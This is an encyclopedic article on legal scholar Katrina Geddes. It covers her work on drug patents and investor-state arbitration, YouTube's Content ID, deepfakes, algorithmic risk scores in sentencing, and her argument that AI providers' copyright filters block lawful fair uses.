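# Katrina Geddes: legal scholar of copyright, technology and generative AI

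## Legal training, academic posts and the copyright rules behind the work

Katrina Geddes is an Australian-trained legal scholar who writes on intellectual property and on how law responds to predictive algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Since summer 2025 she has been an assistant professor at the Ohio State University Moritz College of Law, where she teaches copyright, contracts and AI law. In *Engineering Semiotic Democracy*, forthcoming in the FIU Law Review, she argues that AI tools should let people use copyrighted works in the ways the law already permits. The law professor Christopher Buccafusco wrote in *Generative Fair Use for All* (2026) that the article "helpfully clarifies what we stand to lose" as AI companies sign licensing deals and block some requests. In *The New Art Forgers*, published in the Arizona State Law Journal in 2026, she argues that artists need a right to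 credit rather than broader copyright.

### Career

Geddes graduated in law and commerce from the University of New South Wales in 2011, according to her curriculum vitae, Ohio State University's *Katrina G. Geddes*. Before leaving Australia, she worked in Sydney as a clerk for Justice Robert Macfarlan on the New South Wales Court of Appeal and as a junior associate at King & Wood Mallesons, a large commercial law firm, according to her faculty profile, Ohio State University's *Katrina Geddes*. The court hears appeals from the state's other courts, and a clerk researches points of law for a judge and helps prepare judgments.

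Geddes earned a master of laws in international intellectual property at Cambridge in 2014 and won the Lizette Bentwich Prize in Law there. She earned a master's in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School in 2017. Her work outside Australia also included time at the United Nations Development Programme and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, according to *Katrina Grace Geddes*, a profile by the Institute for International Law and Justice at New York University.

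From 2017 to 2019 Geddes was a research fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and its effects on society. Her work there included teaching, and CopyrightX's *Katrina (Kat) Geddes* lists her as the 2019 head teaching fellow for CopyrightX, a Harvard Law School course on copyright that also takes students from outside the university. She then moved to NYU for a doctorate in law. From 2019 to 2021 she was a fellow at the law school's Engelberg Center, which does research on innovation law and policy, and in 2020 she won first prize in a writing competition. She finished the doctorate in 2023 with a dissertation called "Computational Prediction: The Co-Evolution of Law and Technology", on the harms caused when institutions let algorithms make or guide decisions.

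Geddes held a joint postdoctoral fellowship from fall 2023 to spring 2025. She was based at NYU's Information Law Institute, which studies the law of information and technology, and at the Digital Life Initiative, which studies the social consequences of digital technology at Cornell Tech, Cornell's graduate campus in New York City. Her IILJ and Lawfare profiles still list her as holding the fellowship, which ended before she joined Ohio State. In 2021 she also became a visiting fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, a research center on law, technology and society. She presented work there in September 2023 on algorithms that try to recognize emotions, and became an affiliated fellow in 2025.

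### Patents and the price of medicines

Her earliest articles are about patents, particularly how drug companies keep cheaper competitors off the market. She wrote two of them with Brook Baker, a law professor at Northeastern University and policy analyst for Health GAP, a group that campaigns for access to medicines.

Both deal with investor-state arbitration. Many trade and investment treaties allow a foreign company to claim compensation from a government that has confiscated its investment or treated it unfairly. The company takes the claim to a private panel of arbitrators instead of the country's courts. Lawyers developed the procedure with seized factories and mines in mind, but treaties define "investment" broadly enough to include patents. In 2012 the American drug company Eli Lilly began such a claim against Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), after Canadian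 courts had struck down two of its patents. It eventually asked for at least 500 million Canadian dollars.

While the case was pending, Baker and Geddes (2015), in *Corporate Power Unbound*, warned that the combination of stronger patent rights and stronger investor rights was becoming more dangerous. The United States was then seeking both in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that twelve countries were negotiating. Baker and Geddes recommended that negotiators remove the investment chapters, or at least exclude intellectual property from them, since patent owners already had other ways to enforce their rights. Baker (2013), in a solo paper with the same main title, had already objected that Eli Lilly's theory let expectations about patent policy move only upward. Geddes was still a master's student when the joint article appeared, according to a blog notice by Beth Graham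 (2015).

Eli Lilly's two patents covered new uses of known compounds, one for schizophrenia and one for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Canadian courts had applied the promise doctrine, which required applicants who promised a particular benefit in a patent application to have demonstrated or soundly predicted it by the filing date. Eli Lilly called the doctrine radically new. The panel found that Canadian law had changed only gradually, and that any company investing in a common-law country should expect judges to develop the law. In March 2017, it dismissed Eli Lilly's claims and ordered the company to pay about 5 million Canadian dollars toward Canada's costs. Baker and Geddes (2017) called Canada's win hollow in *The Incredible Shrinking Victory*.

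The ground on which Canada won troubled Baker and Geddes. Canada had argued that a court ruling on property can breach the treaty only if it amounts to a denial of justice, roughly a breakdown of fair legal process. The panel declined to go that far and left room for claims against other judicial conduct that was "sufficiently egregious and shocking". Another company could therefore bring a claim, and the cost of a defense might persuade a poorer government to give way before any panel ruled. Canada's own legal and arbitration costs came to 6.5 million Canadian dollars. Nathaniel Lipkus, writing in Policy Options' *Canada's NAFTA victory a win for judicial sovereignty* (2017), described the same award as "resounding", because the panel had set such a high threshold for liability and found the Canadian doctrine rationally connected to legitimate policy. Lipkus's reading of the award is hard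 to fault, but Baker and Geddes were predicting how governments behave when a claim is possible, and they needed evidence from outside the award to support that prediction.

Baker and Geddes offered three cases of unequal strength. The link between arbitration and policy is fairly direct in Ukraine. The American company Gilead threatened an arbitration claim for 800 million US dollars, and the government settled by canceling the registration of a rival generic hepatitis C drug in return for a lower price on Gilead's own. In Colombia, the Swiss company Novartis gave notice of a claim in April 2016, while the health minister was considering whether to let other firms make its leukemia drug Glivec without its consent. The minister chose price controls instead, but Swiss and American officials had also been pressing Colombia, and at one point funding for the country's peace process seemed to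 be at stake. The Canadian case is the weakest. Canada's Supreme Court abandoned the promise doctrine three months after the award, but it did so by interpreting the Patent Act, and Baker and Geddes concede that traces of outside pressure are hard to find in the judgment. The three cases make a deterrent effect plausible but do not measure it, and Baker and Geddes also concede that nobody can say with certainty that arbitration alone changed any of the policies.

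In her third patent article Geddes, now writing alone, turned to a scheme in the United States. Anyone may use a procedure called inter partes review to ask the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel a patent it should not have granted. A review costs perhaps $300,000 to $500,000, compared with several million for a lawsuit, and the challenger needs less proof. But American states and Indian tribes have sovereign immunity, which protects them from legal claims they have not consented to, and in 2017 the Office's appeal board dismissed challenges to patents owned by state universities in Florida and Maryland. Michael Shore, a Dallas lawyer, saw that a company might get the same protection through a tribe.

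*Sovereign Immunity for Rent* (Geddes, 2019) describes a deal in which the drug company Allergan transferred its patents for the dry-eye drug Restasis to the Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe in upstate New York on September 8, 2017, a week before a hearing on the patents. The Tribe immediately licensed them back to Allergan, exclusively and in perpetuity, and promised to assert its sovereign immunity in any proceeding at the Patent Office. Allergan paid $13.75 million and promised $15 million a year in royalties, at a time when Restasis was bringing in about $1.4 billion a year. The Patent Office's appeal board refused to end its review of the patents. In July 2018 a federal appeals court agreed, reasoning that such a review is more like an agency reconsidering its own decision than one private party suing another.

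Geddes worried that if other companies copied the deal, weak patents would survive and patients would go on paying monopoly prices. But she also saw harm in the board's response, which cut back a protection that tribes need, without action by Congress, while state universities kept theirs. She doubted that the legal differences between states and tribes could justify this, and wondered whether public outrage at the Allergan deal had influenced the board. She puts the Florida and Mohawk rulings less than a month apart, but by the dates in her own notes the gap was thirteen months. Seth Brickey, in *Rent-a-Tribe* (2018), went further in the Tribe's favor, arguing that the agreement was legally effective because only Congress or the tribe itself can waive tribal immunity.

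Geddes is tentative about remedies. She discusses a bill to bar immunity claims in patent reviews and a suggestion that states waive immunity as a condition of federal research money. She also discusses Cheng and Lee's (2018) proposal, in *When Patents are Sovereigns*, to apply antitrust law to patent transfers that make economic sense only as a way to suppress competition. She puts more emphasis on why the Tribe agreed to rent out its immunity, noting that it had an annual budget of 50 million dollars for 13,000 people. She proposes that Congress exempt renewable-energy projects on tribal land from state tax to give tribes better sources of income. That might remove tribes' motive for these deals but not the patent owners', which the antitrust proposal seems to address more directly.

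Her official pages give conflicting dates for some of these articles, which the journals' own pages resolve. The Loyola University Chicago Law Journal dates the second article with Baker to 2017, not 2020 as on the CV. The Fordham journal places the article on tribal immunity at page 767 of its 2019 volume, whereas the CV gives page 429 and the faculty profile gives 2018.

### The copyright rules

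Copyright covers works of authorship, such as books, pictures and songs, and protects the particular way an author expresses something. Ideas, facts and artistic styles remain free for anyone to use. In a picture book about a fox who keeps a lighthouse, for example, copyright covers the text, the pictures and probably the fox itself, whose patched yellow raincoat and brass ear trumpet make it a distinctive character. It does not cover the idea of an animal in a lighthouse or the illustrator's style of gray ink washes and tilted horizons.

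To win an infringement case, the illustrator must show that someone copied from her book and that the result is substantially similar to it, meaning that the two are enough alike in protected expression. American courts word the test in several ways, and many ask how the two works would strike an ordinary observer. A rival's book about a badger who keeps a lighthouse, in the same gray washes, would probably not infringe, even if the rival had studied the fox book page by page. A poster of the fox with its patched coat and ear trumpet would probably infringe, even if the seller had recolored the coat green.

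Substantial similarity does not end the case, because the defendant may still prove fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. Suppose a fan draws a free web comic in which the fox leads the harbor workers out on strike, to mock the book's cozy view of working life. A court would weigh four factors, which Congress wrote into the Copyright Act:

1. The purpose and character of the use. The comic comments on the book and earns nothing, which helps the fan. A shop that printed the fox on mugs would do badly here.
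2. The nature of the original work. Copyright protects an imaginative story more strongly than, say, a tide table, so this factor helps the illustrator.
3. The amount of the work that the user took, and how important that part is. The fan borrowed the fox, which matters a good deal to the book, but none of its pages or text.
4. The effect on the market for the original, or on its value. Hardly anyone would read the strike comic in place of the picture book. The factor also takes in markets that the illustrator might reasonably license, such as toys or sequels, and there the mugs could do real harm.

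There is no formula for combining these. Although both copied the same fox, the fan would probably win and the mug shop would probably lose.

A developer that trains a generative AI model on the picture book normally copies all of it, and without a license must usually rely on fair use. A user who then asks the model for a badger in gray washes may get an image that shares only an idea and a style with the book. Geddes (2024), in *How Art Became Posthuman*, criticizes copyright owners for asking courts to find AI output infringing without substantial similarity and to prohibit unlicensed training, which in her view extracts only information that copyright does not protect. She also objects to AI providers automatically blocking or altering requests for copyrighted material, because fair use is "a fact-specific inquiry". A filter that refuses every request for the fox would block the strike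 comic as well as the mugs.

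## Articles on platforms, deepfakes and predictive algorithms

### YouTube's copyright filter

Geddes's concern about copyright filters began with those on video platforms. In *Meet Your New Overlords* (Geddes, 2020), published in the Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts, she asked what happens to fair use when platforms use software to determine which uses of copyrighted works may stay online. Her main example is Content ID, which YouTube uses to check new uploads against a database of works that copyright owners have supplied.

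When Content ID finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its audience, or run advertisements on it and split the revenue with YouTube. Owners can set a default response, so a video can be blocked without anyone reviewing it. An uploader who objects must first ask the owner to reconsider. If the owner refuses, the uploader can appeal, and the owner can respond with a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The Act shields platforms from liability for users' infringements if they promptly remove the material named in such notices. A user who receives three of these notices can lose their account.

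YouTube concedes that automated systems cannot determine fair use. Geddes argues that Content ID settles the question anyway, by treating every match as infringement unless the user shows otherwise. Defendants have to prove fair use in court too, but the copyright owner must sue first, and the work normally stays available in the meantime. YouTube imposes the penalty at the start, when delay can do the most harm. In 2008, it removed advertisements for John McCain's presidential campaign at the height of the election season because they contained snippets of television news.

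It is harder to say how often this happens. Users dispute fewer than one percent of Content ID claims, which Geddes takes as a sign that they feel powerless, but the figure could also be low because most claims are correct. She also cites research that found 28.4 percent of takedown requests to be of questionable validity, but those were requests under the statute, not Content ID matches.

Her best-known example is the "Harlem Shake", a craze in which people filmed themselves dancing to a track by the producer Baauer. Fans' videos earned Baauer's label more than $4.5 million in advertising revenue. Geddes says most of them would probably have qualified as fair use. That is doubtful, because they used the recording as their soundtrack and record companies commonly license music for video. She is more persuasive about the money, since a court that awards an infringer's profits to the owner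 includes only those attributable to the infringement, whereas Content ID lets the owner collect even on what the dancers added.

The article also relied on fair use becoming steadily more generous. Geddes cited a 2019 ruling in favor of *Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!*, a Star Trek version of a Dr. Seuss book. An appeals court reversed that ruling in December 2020, and in 2023 the Supreme Court gave more weight to commercial purpose in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince. Fewer commercial remixes are likely to qualify as fair use now than she supposed, but this change in the law does not make software better at identifying those that do.

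The overlords of the title are the platforms. Geddes takes the word technofeudalism from Eric Posner and Glen Weyl's book *Radical Markets* (2018) and uses it to describe the systematic exploitation of platform users. Users supply data and creative work without pay in return for access, much as serfs gave up part of their harvest for the use of land. Few users know what their data are worth, and leaving is hard when their friends and audiences stay.

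Dal Yong Jin and Andrew Feenberg, whom Geddes quotes, object that profiting from an activity does not make it exploited labor. Telephone companies profit from conversations, but nobody calls talking on the phone work. Geddes answers that many people who upload videos are trying to earn a living, and that diverting their income is unfair whatever one calls other users' activity. This is a good answer for professional YouTubers, but it does not cover the billions of ordinary users to whom she also applies the feudal comparison. Morozov criticized feudal language itself in *Critique of Neofeudal Reason*, complaining that it gives well-known writers a media-friendly way to recycle their arguments. Geddes's legal case against Content ID would be just as strong without the feudal comparison.

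She lists direct remedies, including penalties for removing lawful videos, an exception for users' noncommercial work, and splitting advertising revenue according to how much of a video matches. She calls these "Band-Aid solutions" because they leave the platforms' power intact. Instead she considers treating personal data either as labor, so that a union could bargain over it or call a "data strike", or as part of a person's identity, which nobody could sell. She does not choose between them. Neither approach would do much for someone whose parody YouTube has just blocked, though the direct remedies would help.

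### Deepfakes and trust in sight

*Meet Your New Overlords* touches on deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with machine learning. In one, fans of *Game of Thrones* had used footage from the series to show one of its heroes, Jon Snow, apologizing for the final season. Geddes expected filters to have increasing difficulty with such mixtures of borrowed and new material.

In her next article, *Ocularcentrism and Deepfakes*, Geddes (2021) asks why fake video persuades viewers so easily. She blames ocularcentrism, the habit of trusting sight above the other senses as a source of knowledge. In a society with this habit, people treat seeing something through a camera as knowing it. She places deepfakes in a longer history of image manipulation techniques that exploited this trust, and evaluates several responses, including copyright law.

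Copyright is a practical remedy for deepfakes in one respect, because platforms already have a procedure for removing infringing videos. But the copyright usually belongs to whoever shot the original footage, who may not be the person whose face appears in the fake. A politician could not use it against a deepfake made from a broadcaster's film unless the broadcaster agreed to help. Some deepfakes, perhaps including Jon Snow's apology, could also qualify as fair use. And infringement generally doesn't depend on whether a video is true.

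The Fordham journal's abstract opens with the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, by a crowd that believed false claims of election fraud. Those claims spread largely as speech and text, so the article's diagnosis, excessive trust in sight, can explain only part of the problem. People also judge a video by who supplied it, and American courts require a party that offers a recording to produce evidence that it is what the party says it is. The debate has since moved in that direction. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) assesses the threat that deepfakes pose to truth by asking how they will affect the law of evidence.

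### Risk scores and the legal subject

Judges often have to predict what an injured person would have earned, which parent will provide the better home, or whether a defendant will commit another crime. Algorithms increasingly make the last of these predictions. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, published in a Vanderbilt law journal, Geddes (2023) argues that disclosing these algorithms and removing their bias, as most critics want, may not be enough, because even a transparent and unbiased algorithm can weaken a court's claim to know the person it is judging. An earlier version with the same title (Geddes, 2022) appeared in the proceedings of FAccT, a computing conference on fairness and accountability.

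Geddes uses "legal subject" to mean the law's conception of the person to whom it assigns rights or blame. This conception can be sparse, as in a constitution, which requires only an abstract holder of rights. Criminal law requires far more detail because its penalties are so severe. It assumes that defendants can understand the law, form their own intentions and act on them, and that their future is not already determined. Without these assumptions, it would be hard to justify punishing anyone.

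This picture is fairly modern. Earlier courts relied on a defendant's reputation in the community and did not try to find out what the defendant had been thinking. Sorting people by category has a long history. At the turn of the twentieth century, American life insurers began to score applicants on paper, starting from the ratio of height to weight and adding or subtracting points for factors such as family history. A 1927 parole prediction tool included the nationality or race of the offender's father among its twenty-one factors.

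Geddes sees today's risk score as a descendant of these methods. The score produces what she calls an algorithmic subject, a profile assembled from patterns in other people's data. The "death" in her title refers to the point at which a court no longer needs to hear from defendants to describe them.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe one example, the case of Eric Loomis, in *Algorithms and Autonomy*. In February 2013, Michael Vang fired a shotgun from a stolen car into a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Shortly afterward, Vang and Loomis crashed the car into a snowbank and ran. Loomis denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to lesser charges. Before sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge saw a report with scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The scores came from COMPAS, a commercial tool now sold by Equivant.

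COMPAS draws on a defendant's criminal file and an interview, covering matters such as age at first arrest, earlier offenses, work and drug use. The software compares the answers with data on other offenders and returns a score from 1 to 10. Suppose 60 of every 100 past offenders with a profile like Loomis's were arrested again within two years. The score would be accurate about the group, but the judge could not tell from it whether Loomis belonged with the 60 or the 40. Loomis might be able to help by explaining that he had stopped seeing the friends he used to get into trouble with, or had a child on the way, but the score leaves out any reason that COMPAS does not cover.

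Geddes thinks Loomis loses several things when such a score guides his sentence. He cannot change the score himself, since it depends on how strangers behaved. He may not be able to persuade the judge to disregard it, because people tend to give a number more weight than a story, especially when they cannot see how it was calculated. And if the judge adds years to his sentence to prevent future crimes, he loses the chance to prove the prediction wrong, while the extra time in prison makes it harder to avoid crime afterward.

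He also loses part of his say in the case. About 95 percent of American defendants never go to trial, and few of those who do choose to testify, so the right to address the judge before sentencing is a rare chance to speak for themselves. Geddes values this right even when it does not shorten the sentence, because defendants may find it easier to accept an outcome they had a part in, and judges learn about the lives of the people they punish.

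The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's challenge in 2016. According to Geddes, the court admitted that it did not know how COMPAS had calculated the score, but thought it enough that Loomis could check his own answers and dispute the result. Her account leaves out that the court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required written warnings about the tool's weaknesses. These limits would probably not reassure her, since a judge can follow the rule and still let the score influence how they read the rest of the file.

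Her deeper objection is to judging anyone on statistics alone. If 99 percent of the audience at a concert sneaked in without paying, any one person there very probably has no ticket. If the police could prosecute anyone there on that basis, the law would punish ticket holders for what other people did and give them no reason to keep buying tickets.

The analogy is weaker at sentencing. The concertgoer may have done nothing wrong, but Loomis had pleaded guilty, and the remaining question was partly about the future, which no eyewitness can have seen. Geddes recognizes this difference, and argues that locking people up for crimes they have not yet committed was already hard to reconcile with the rest of criminal law and that algorithms make it worse.

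The strongest objection is that human judges generalize from groups too. An experienced judge who thinks "I have seen a hundred like him" is also making a statistical prediction, from a smaller sample and with no record of the method. Geddes accepts that a white judge from a wealthy area may be unable to imagine a better future for a poor Black neighborhood. She answers that existing injustice does not excuse adding more, and that a person is at least capable of expecting the future to differ from the past, whereas an algorithm can work only from historical data. Her example is the formula that predicted British school grades during the pandemic, under which a brilliant student at a weak school could not get a higher grade than the school's past students had achieved.

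Judges can see the exception, but it is unclear how often they do, and some of Geddes's own evidence counts against relying on their discretion. She cites research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on the judges who responded most to risk scores. Among these judges, the probability of incarceration for Black defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to white defendants, and sentences grew about 17 percent longer. But the judges were also more likely to depart from a high score when the defendant was white, so part of the harm came from the human discretion that Geddes wants to protect. A fair test would compare sentences with and without the score. The result might differ for bail, where she accepts that a low score can keep people out of jail.

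Another reply is that every decision closes off some possibilities, whether or not a judge uses an algorithm. Geddes answers with the example of an employer who has three applicants for one job. Hiring anyone disappoints the other two, but an algorithm with no data on people like the third applicant will never recommend that person, so the employer may not even consider hiring them. A further reply is that a human still makes the final decision. Geddes doubts that this helps much when the human is overworked and inclined to trust the algorithm's score.

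The philosopher Renée Jorgensen takes a middle position. She argues that the right to be treated as an individual allows statistical prediction if people can know in advance which facts will count against them and can act to avoid them. It rules out using traits they did not choose. A score based on past convictions might meet this standard, but the 1927 parole tool would not. Geddes also objects to predictors that people cannot change, but her objection extends to avoidable ones, because they would still leave the court with a picture of Loomis that he had little part in making.

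Still, Geddes does not call for a ban, and she says she is not trying to settle whether risk scores are useful. She instead proposes a new idea of the legal subject. Drawing on the legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky, she argues that the old picture of a self-sufficient individual was never realistic, since people become capable of running their own lives through their families, communities and institutions. Crime has social causes that no defendant controls, and a tool that looks for danger only in the individual misses them.

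Geddes does not say how a judge should apply her view of the person in everyday cases, but one study she cites suggests what might change. Judges in the study normally treated a defendant's poverty as a reason for leniency, but after they saw a risk score, poverty made prison more likely. A judge who shared Geddes's view would use the same facts to understand the defendant's situation and ask what might improve it.

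### The dissertation and later work

These arguments belong to her NYU dissertation project on computational prediction. According to the IILJ profile, the dissertation studied ethical and epistemological harms, and the Loomis case involves both. The epistemological harm is that the court judges Loomis by what it knows about a group and learns less about him. The ethical harm is that he loses some control over his future and some of his standing as a person who can answer for himself. The dissertation's subtitle, "The Co-Evolution of Law and Technology", also fits her history of criminal trials, in which the law's idea of a person changed along with the available methods of proof.

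Geddes sees the same change outside the courts, in people who refresh their credit scores and wear fitness trackers, and in borrowers who do things only because they will look good in the data. She followed the article with "Artificial Intelligence and the End of Autonomy", in volume 34 of the Cornell Journal of Law and Public Policy. She presented that work in an online lecture series at Goethe University Frankfurt in December 2022, then at Yale and the University of Colorado in the first half of 2023, while finishing her doctorate.

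Her next article on deepfakes is "The Inconsentability of Deepfakes", which Ohio State University lists as forthcoming in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology in 2027.

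## The case for letting AI users make fair uses

Content ID compares a finished video with a database, so the uploader already has a work to defend. With output blocking, an AI provider refuses or alters requests that might produce copyrighted material, which can stop the user from making the work at all. Geddes discussed this problem in *How Art Became Posthuman*, a draft dated June 14, 2024, which she later revised and renamed *Engineering Semiotic Democracy*. In September 2026, Ohio State University still listed the article as forthcoming in Florida International University's *FIU Law Review*.

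### One paper, two titles

Semiotic democracy is a condition in which ordinary people, not only media owners, can make and remake cultural meaning. The media scholar John Fiske coined the term in the late 1980s, according to Katyal's *Semiotic Disobedience* (2006). Fiske was writing about television, whose viewers could reinterpret a program but seldom make one. Geddes applies the idea to tools that let people with no artistic training produce elaborate pictures and videos.

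Geddes addressed the 2024 draft largely to Congress. In the abstract, she complains that lawmakers worry about only two outcomes, the disappearance of human artists and the flight of technology investment to countries with weaker intellectual property laws. Copyright owners and technology companies dominate the debate, and users' interest in expressing themselves gets little attention. She asks Congress to protect users from the fear of infringement suits and considers four ways to do it.

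The later version, as Buccafusco describes it, puts more pressure on AI companies. His review discusses a request that ChatGPT refused and mentions none of the four proposals. But the central argument was already in the draft. Geddes summarized it on the social network Bluesky while she was still a postdoctoral fellow, calling the draft her "job talk paper", which academics present when they apply for professorships. She wrote that if the public benefit of generative AI is that it democratizes cultural production, AI vendors should stop preventing users from making fair uses.

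Geddes also joined the law professors Catherine Sharkey and Bryan Choi on a conference panel about AI liability, which Lawfare released as a podcast, *Old Laws, New Tech* (2024). Another article, "Propertizing AI", is forthcoming in George Washington University's journal of law and technology.

### Holding AI companies to their own defense

The argument starts from AI companies' claim in court that unlicensed training is fair use partly because their models help other people create. Jotwell, which published Buccafusco's review, quotes the companies describing generative AI as a "radically transformational tool for creators of many kinds". The claim matters under the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original, because courts may weigh the public benefits of the copying against the copyright owner's losses. The Supreme Court did so in 2021, when it ruled for Google in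 a dispute over software code.

The same companies that claim fair use for themselves refuse customers' requests involving copyrighted characters, including requests that could lead to a lawful parody or commentary. Geddes concludes that the public gets less than the companies promised the courts.

The inconsistency is real, but its size is hard to judge. Someone who asks for a badger in a lighthouse loses nothing when a provider blocks Mickey Mouse, and a court could find the benefit from the requests still allowed large enough. The argument would be stronger with a count of the lawful requests the filters refuse. Geddes could reply that a count would understate the loss, because the blocked requests involve the characters people most want to argue about.

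Some of the people semiotic democracy should favor are wary of AI for other reasons. *New currents*, an editorial in a fan-studies journal, describes how fans of the television series *Supernatural* were upset when the writing tool Sudowrite produced text with details of the Omegaverse, a fictional setting they had invented. They had been remaking popular culture for years without AI, and now a commercial product was drawing on their work. Tang's *Creative Labor and Platform Capitalism* (2025) criticizes the literature on semiotic democracy more broadly for portraying creativity as passion and self-fulfillment.

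### The refused Captain America

Geddes asked ChatGPT for a picture of Captain America as a queer Black man from Brooklyn. ChatGPT refused, citing a content policy against generating certain copyrighted characters. Buccafusco thinks the picture would probably have been a fair use.

It would need to be a fair use, because a recognizable Captain America is likely to be substantially similar to Marvel's. Copyright protects characters more abstractly than most things, so even showing one in a new pose and setting can infringe. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, calls this the "Snoopy problem" in *The Mouse and the Model* (2025). He is the main defender of the licensing deals that Geddes's argument calls into question.

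Geddes has a good fair use case if she wants the picture for a free blog post about who gets to represent the country. She would be changing the character's identity to comment on the original, and nobody would look at one picture instead of buying a comic. Her case is less certain if the picture only recasts the hero. Marvel made Sam Wilson, a Black character, Captain America in 2014 and introduced a gay Captain America, Aaron Fischer, in 2021, so it could argue that she was entering a market it already serves. The same picture would be harder to defend on a T-shirt.

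ChatGPT cannot determine which of these the user intends. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), an article on copyright at each stage of making and using AI, predicts that many outputs will be highly transformative but says that no advance analysis can cover every case. Its examples are images that illustrate an academic article and images used as backgrounds for a music video. A blanket rule on images of Captain America would either block the blog post or help the T-shirt seller.

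It is also unclear whose use counts, since the user may want the picture only for a blog, while the provider makes it as part of a paid service. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled against a Michigan copy shop that sold packets of course readings, regardless of whether students might have been free to copy the readings themselves. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI company. For Geddes's argument to succeed, either a court must treat the user as the one making the picture or the law must change.

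### Four proposals for Congress

All four proposals come from the 2024 draft. The simplest is a non-commercial use provision. The fan in the earlier example, who drew the fox leading a strike, now has to rely on a defense whose outcome is uncertain until a court rules. The provision would make such uses lawful as long as the fan was not selling anything. Canada has had a similar rule since 2012, which lets individuals use published works in new non-commercial works if this does not substantially harm the market for the original. For AI, Congress would also have to protect the company that generates the picture, or the company would still have a reason to refuse to generate it.

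The draft suggests compulsory licenses for commercial outputs. The shop could put an AI-generated fox on its mugs without the illustrator's consent, but would have to pay a fee set by law or by a public body. American law already has a license like this for cover versions of songs. Setting a fee is harder for an AI picture than for a song, because the picture might borrow a whole character, a yellow raincoat or nothing that copyright protects. A flat fee on every commercial output would make people pay for ideas and styles that are now free. The license for cover songs also forbids changing a song's basic melody or fundamental character, so it excludes the kind of remaking that Geddes wants to encourage.

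In 2024, Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun made a related proposal to let copyright owners opt out of AI training and to compensate them through a levy on AI providers. Sag argues that collective payment schemes of this kind cannot work at the scale of the internet.

The next proposal is a safe harbor for AI providers, modeled on the one in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. That safe harbor lets a platform like YouTube wait for a takedown notice instead of checking every upload in advance. With similar protection, an AI provider could answer requests first and deal with complaints later. The provider probably cannot rely on the existing Act, because its own model makes the picture.

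A new safe harbor would weaken the legal reason for blocking outputs, but providers might still block them. YouTube built its Content ID filter when it already had a safe harbor. An AI provider also cannot take back a picture once a user has downloaded it, so the obvious way to act on a complaint is to block similar requests in future.

Finally, Geddes suggests that the law could presume that the user is the author of an AI output. In 2023 the US Copyright Office said that users "do not exercise ultimate creative control" over what a model makes from their prompts. According to Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, the Office's later position is that copyright requires a human author and does not cover AI-generated expression, but that using AI as an aid does not disqualify a work. Blaszczyk writes in *Posthuman Copyright* that the human contribution need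 only be more than trivial. *Prompting the E-Brushes* (2024) argues that users who make substantial use of AI in their creative process deserve recognition as authors. Geddes's presumption would go further, since anyone who disputed the user's authorship would have to disprove it.

The presumption would let the fan stop others from copying what the fan had added to the strike comic. It would not defeat the illustrator's claim, and might make the fan the obvious person to sue. But it could help with the copy-shop problem by encouraging courts to look at the user's purpose instead of the provider's. It is also the proposal that Geddes's own case for AI depends on least, because the draft treats ordinary people's art as valuable "irrespective of the legal status or exchange value of the resulting output".

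The non-commercial provision would fit the Captain America request best if it covered providers. But none of the four would require a provider to generate anything. A provider could still refuse in order to please a business partner or avoid bad publicity.

### Buccafusco's review and Sag's defense of licensing

In a review, Buccafusco calls Geddes's contribution important and writes that AI is less valuable as an aid to creativity if its users cannot make parodies like 2 Live Crew's "Pretty Woman" or the Air Pirates' Mickey Mouse. Buccafusco also warns that demands for models to memorize less of their training data could burden lawful speech, since a model must be able to reproduce Mickey Mouse to parody him.

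The 2 Live Crew example is more helpful than the Air Pirates one. In 1994, the Supreme Court held that 2 Live Crew's commercial parody of a Roy Orbison song could be a fair use. The Air Pirates, underground cartoonists who showed Mickey having sex and taking drugs, lost to Disney in 1978, when an appeals court found they had copied more than their parody needed. They might do better under the 1994 ruling, but a cautious provider could cite their case as a reason to block.

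Many AI tools would refuse the Air Pirates' Mickey anyway because of its sexual content. Buccafusco similarly argues that if ChatGPT refuses to make the queer Captain America because it blocks sexual material, copyright is not the problem. Geddes acknowledges that some refusals have this cause. In her case ChatGPT cited its rule on copyrighted characters, but a chatbot's account of why it refused is not always reliable. A better test would be to ask for an ordinary Captain America, and then for a queer Black superhero of the user's own invention. If the tool refused only the ordinary Captain America, copyright would be the likely reason. If it refused only the invented hero, changing copyright law would not help, and the provider would need to justify a different kind of censorship.

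According to Buccafusco, Geddes also concedes in the article that platforms were blocking lawful material long before generative AI, and that AI may leave some creators with fewer skills even as it lets people who would never have drawn or painted express their ideas.

Buccafusco contrasts Geddes's article with the work of Sag, who thinks that deals between AI companies and copyright owners may be the best arrangement available. Sag (2026), in *Copyright's Jagged Frontier*, agrees with Geddes that filters will block lawful expression and threaten the democratizing potential of AI. But Sag thinks filters are necessary in practice. Courts in the first cases on AI training treated safeguards against infringing output as relevant to whether the training was fair. An AI company also cannot safely assume that only the user is responsible for an infringing picture, because in Sag's reading, courts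 ask whether the company could have foreseen the infringement and whether it took reasonable precautions.

This is a problem for Geddes even though the companies' position is inconsistent. A company that took her advice and dropped its filters would offer the public more, but would weaken another part of its fair use defense. It could try to block only the infringing outputs, but no filter can reliably identify them.

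Sag expects filters to lead to licensing, as they did on YouTube. Content ID has paid copyright owners more than $12 billion, and owners choose to earn money from over 90 percent of claims instead of blocking the video. Sag concludes that a system built to block material can end up making most of it available. In 2020, Geddes drew a different lesson, also true of YouTube, from the "Harlem Shake" fans, who kept their videos online but lost the money.

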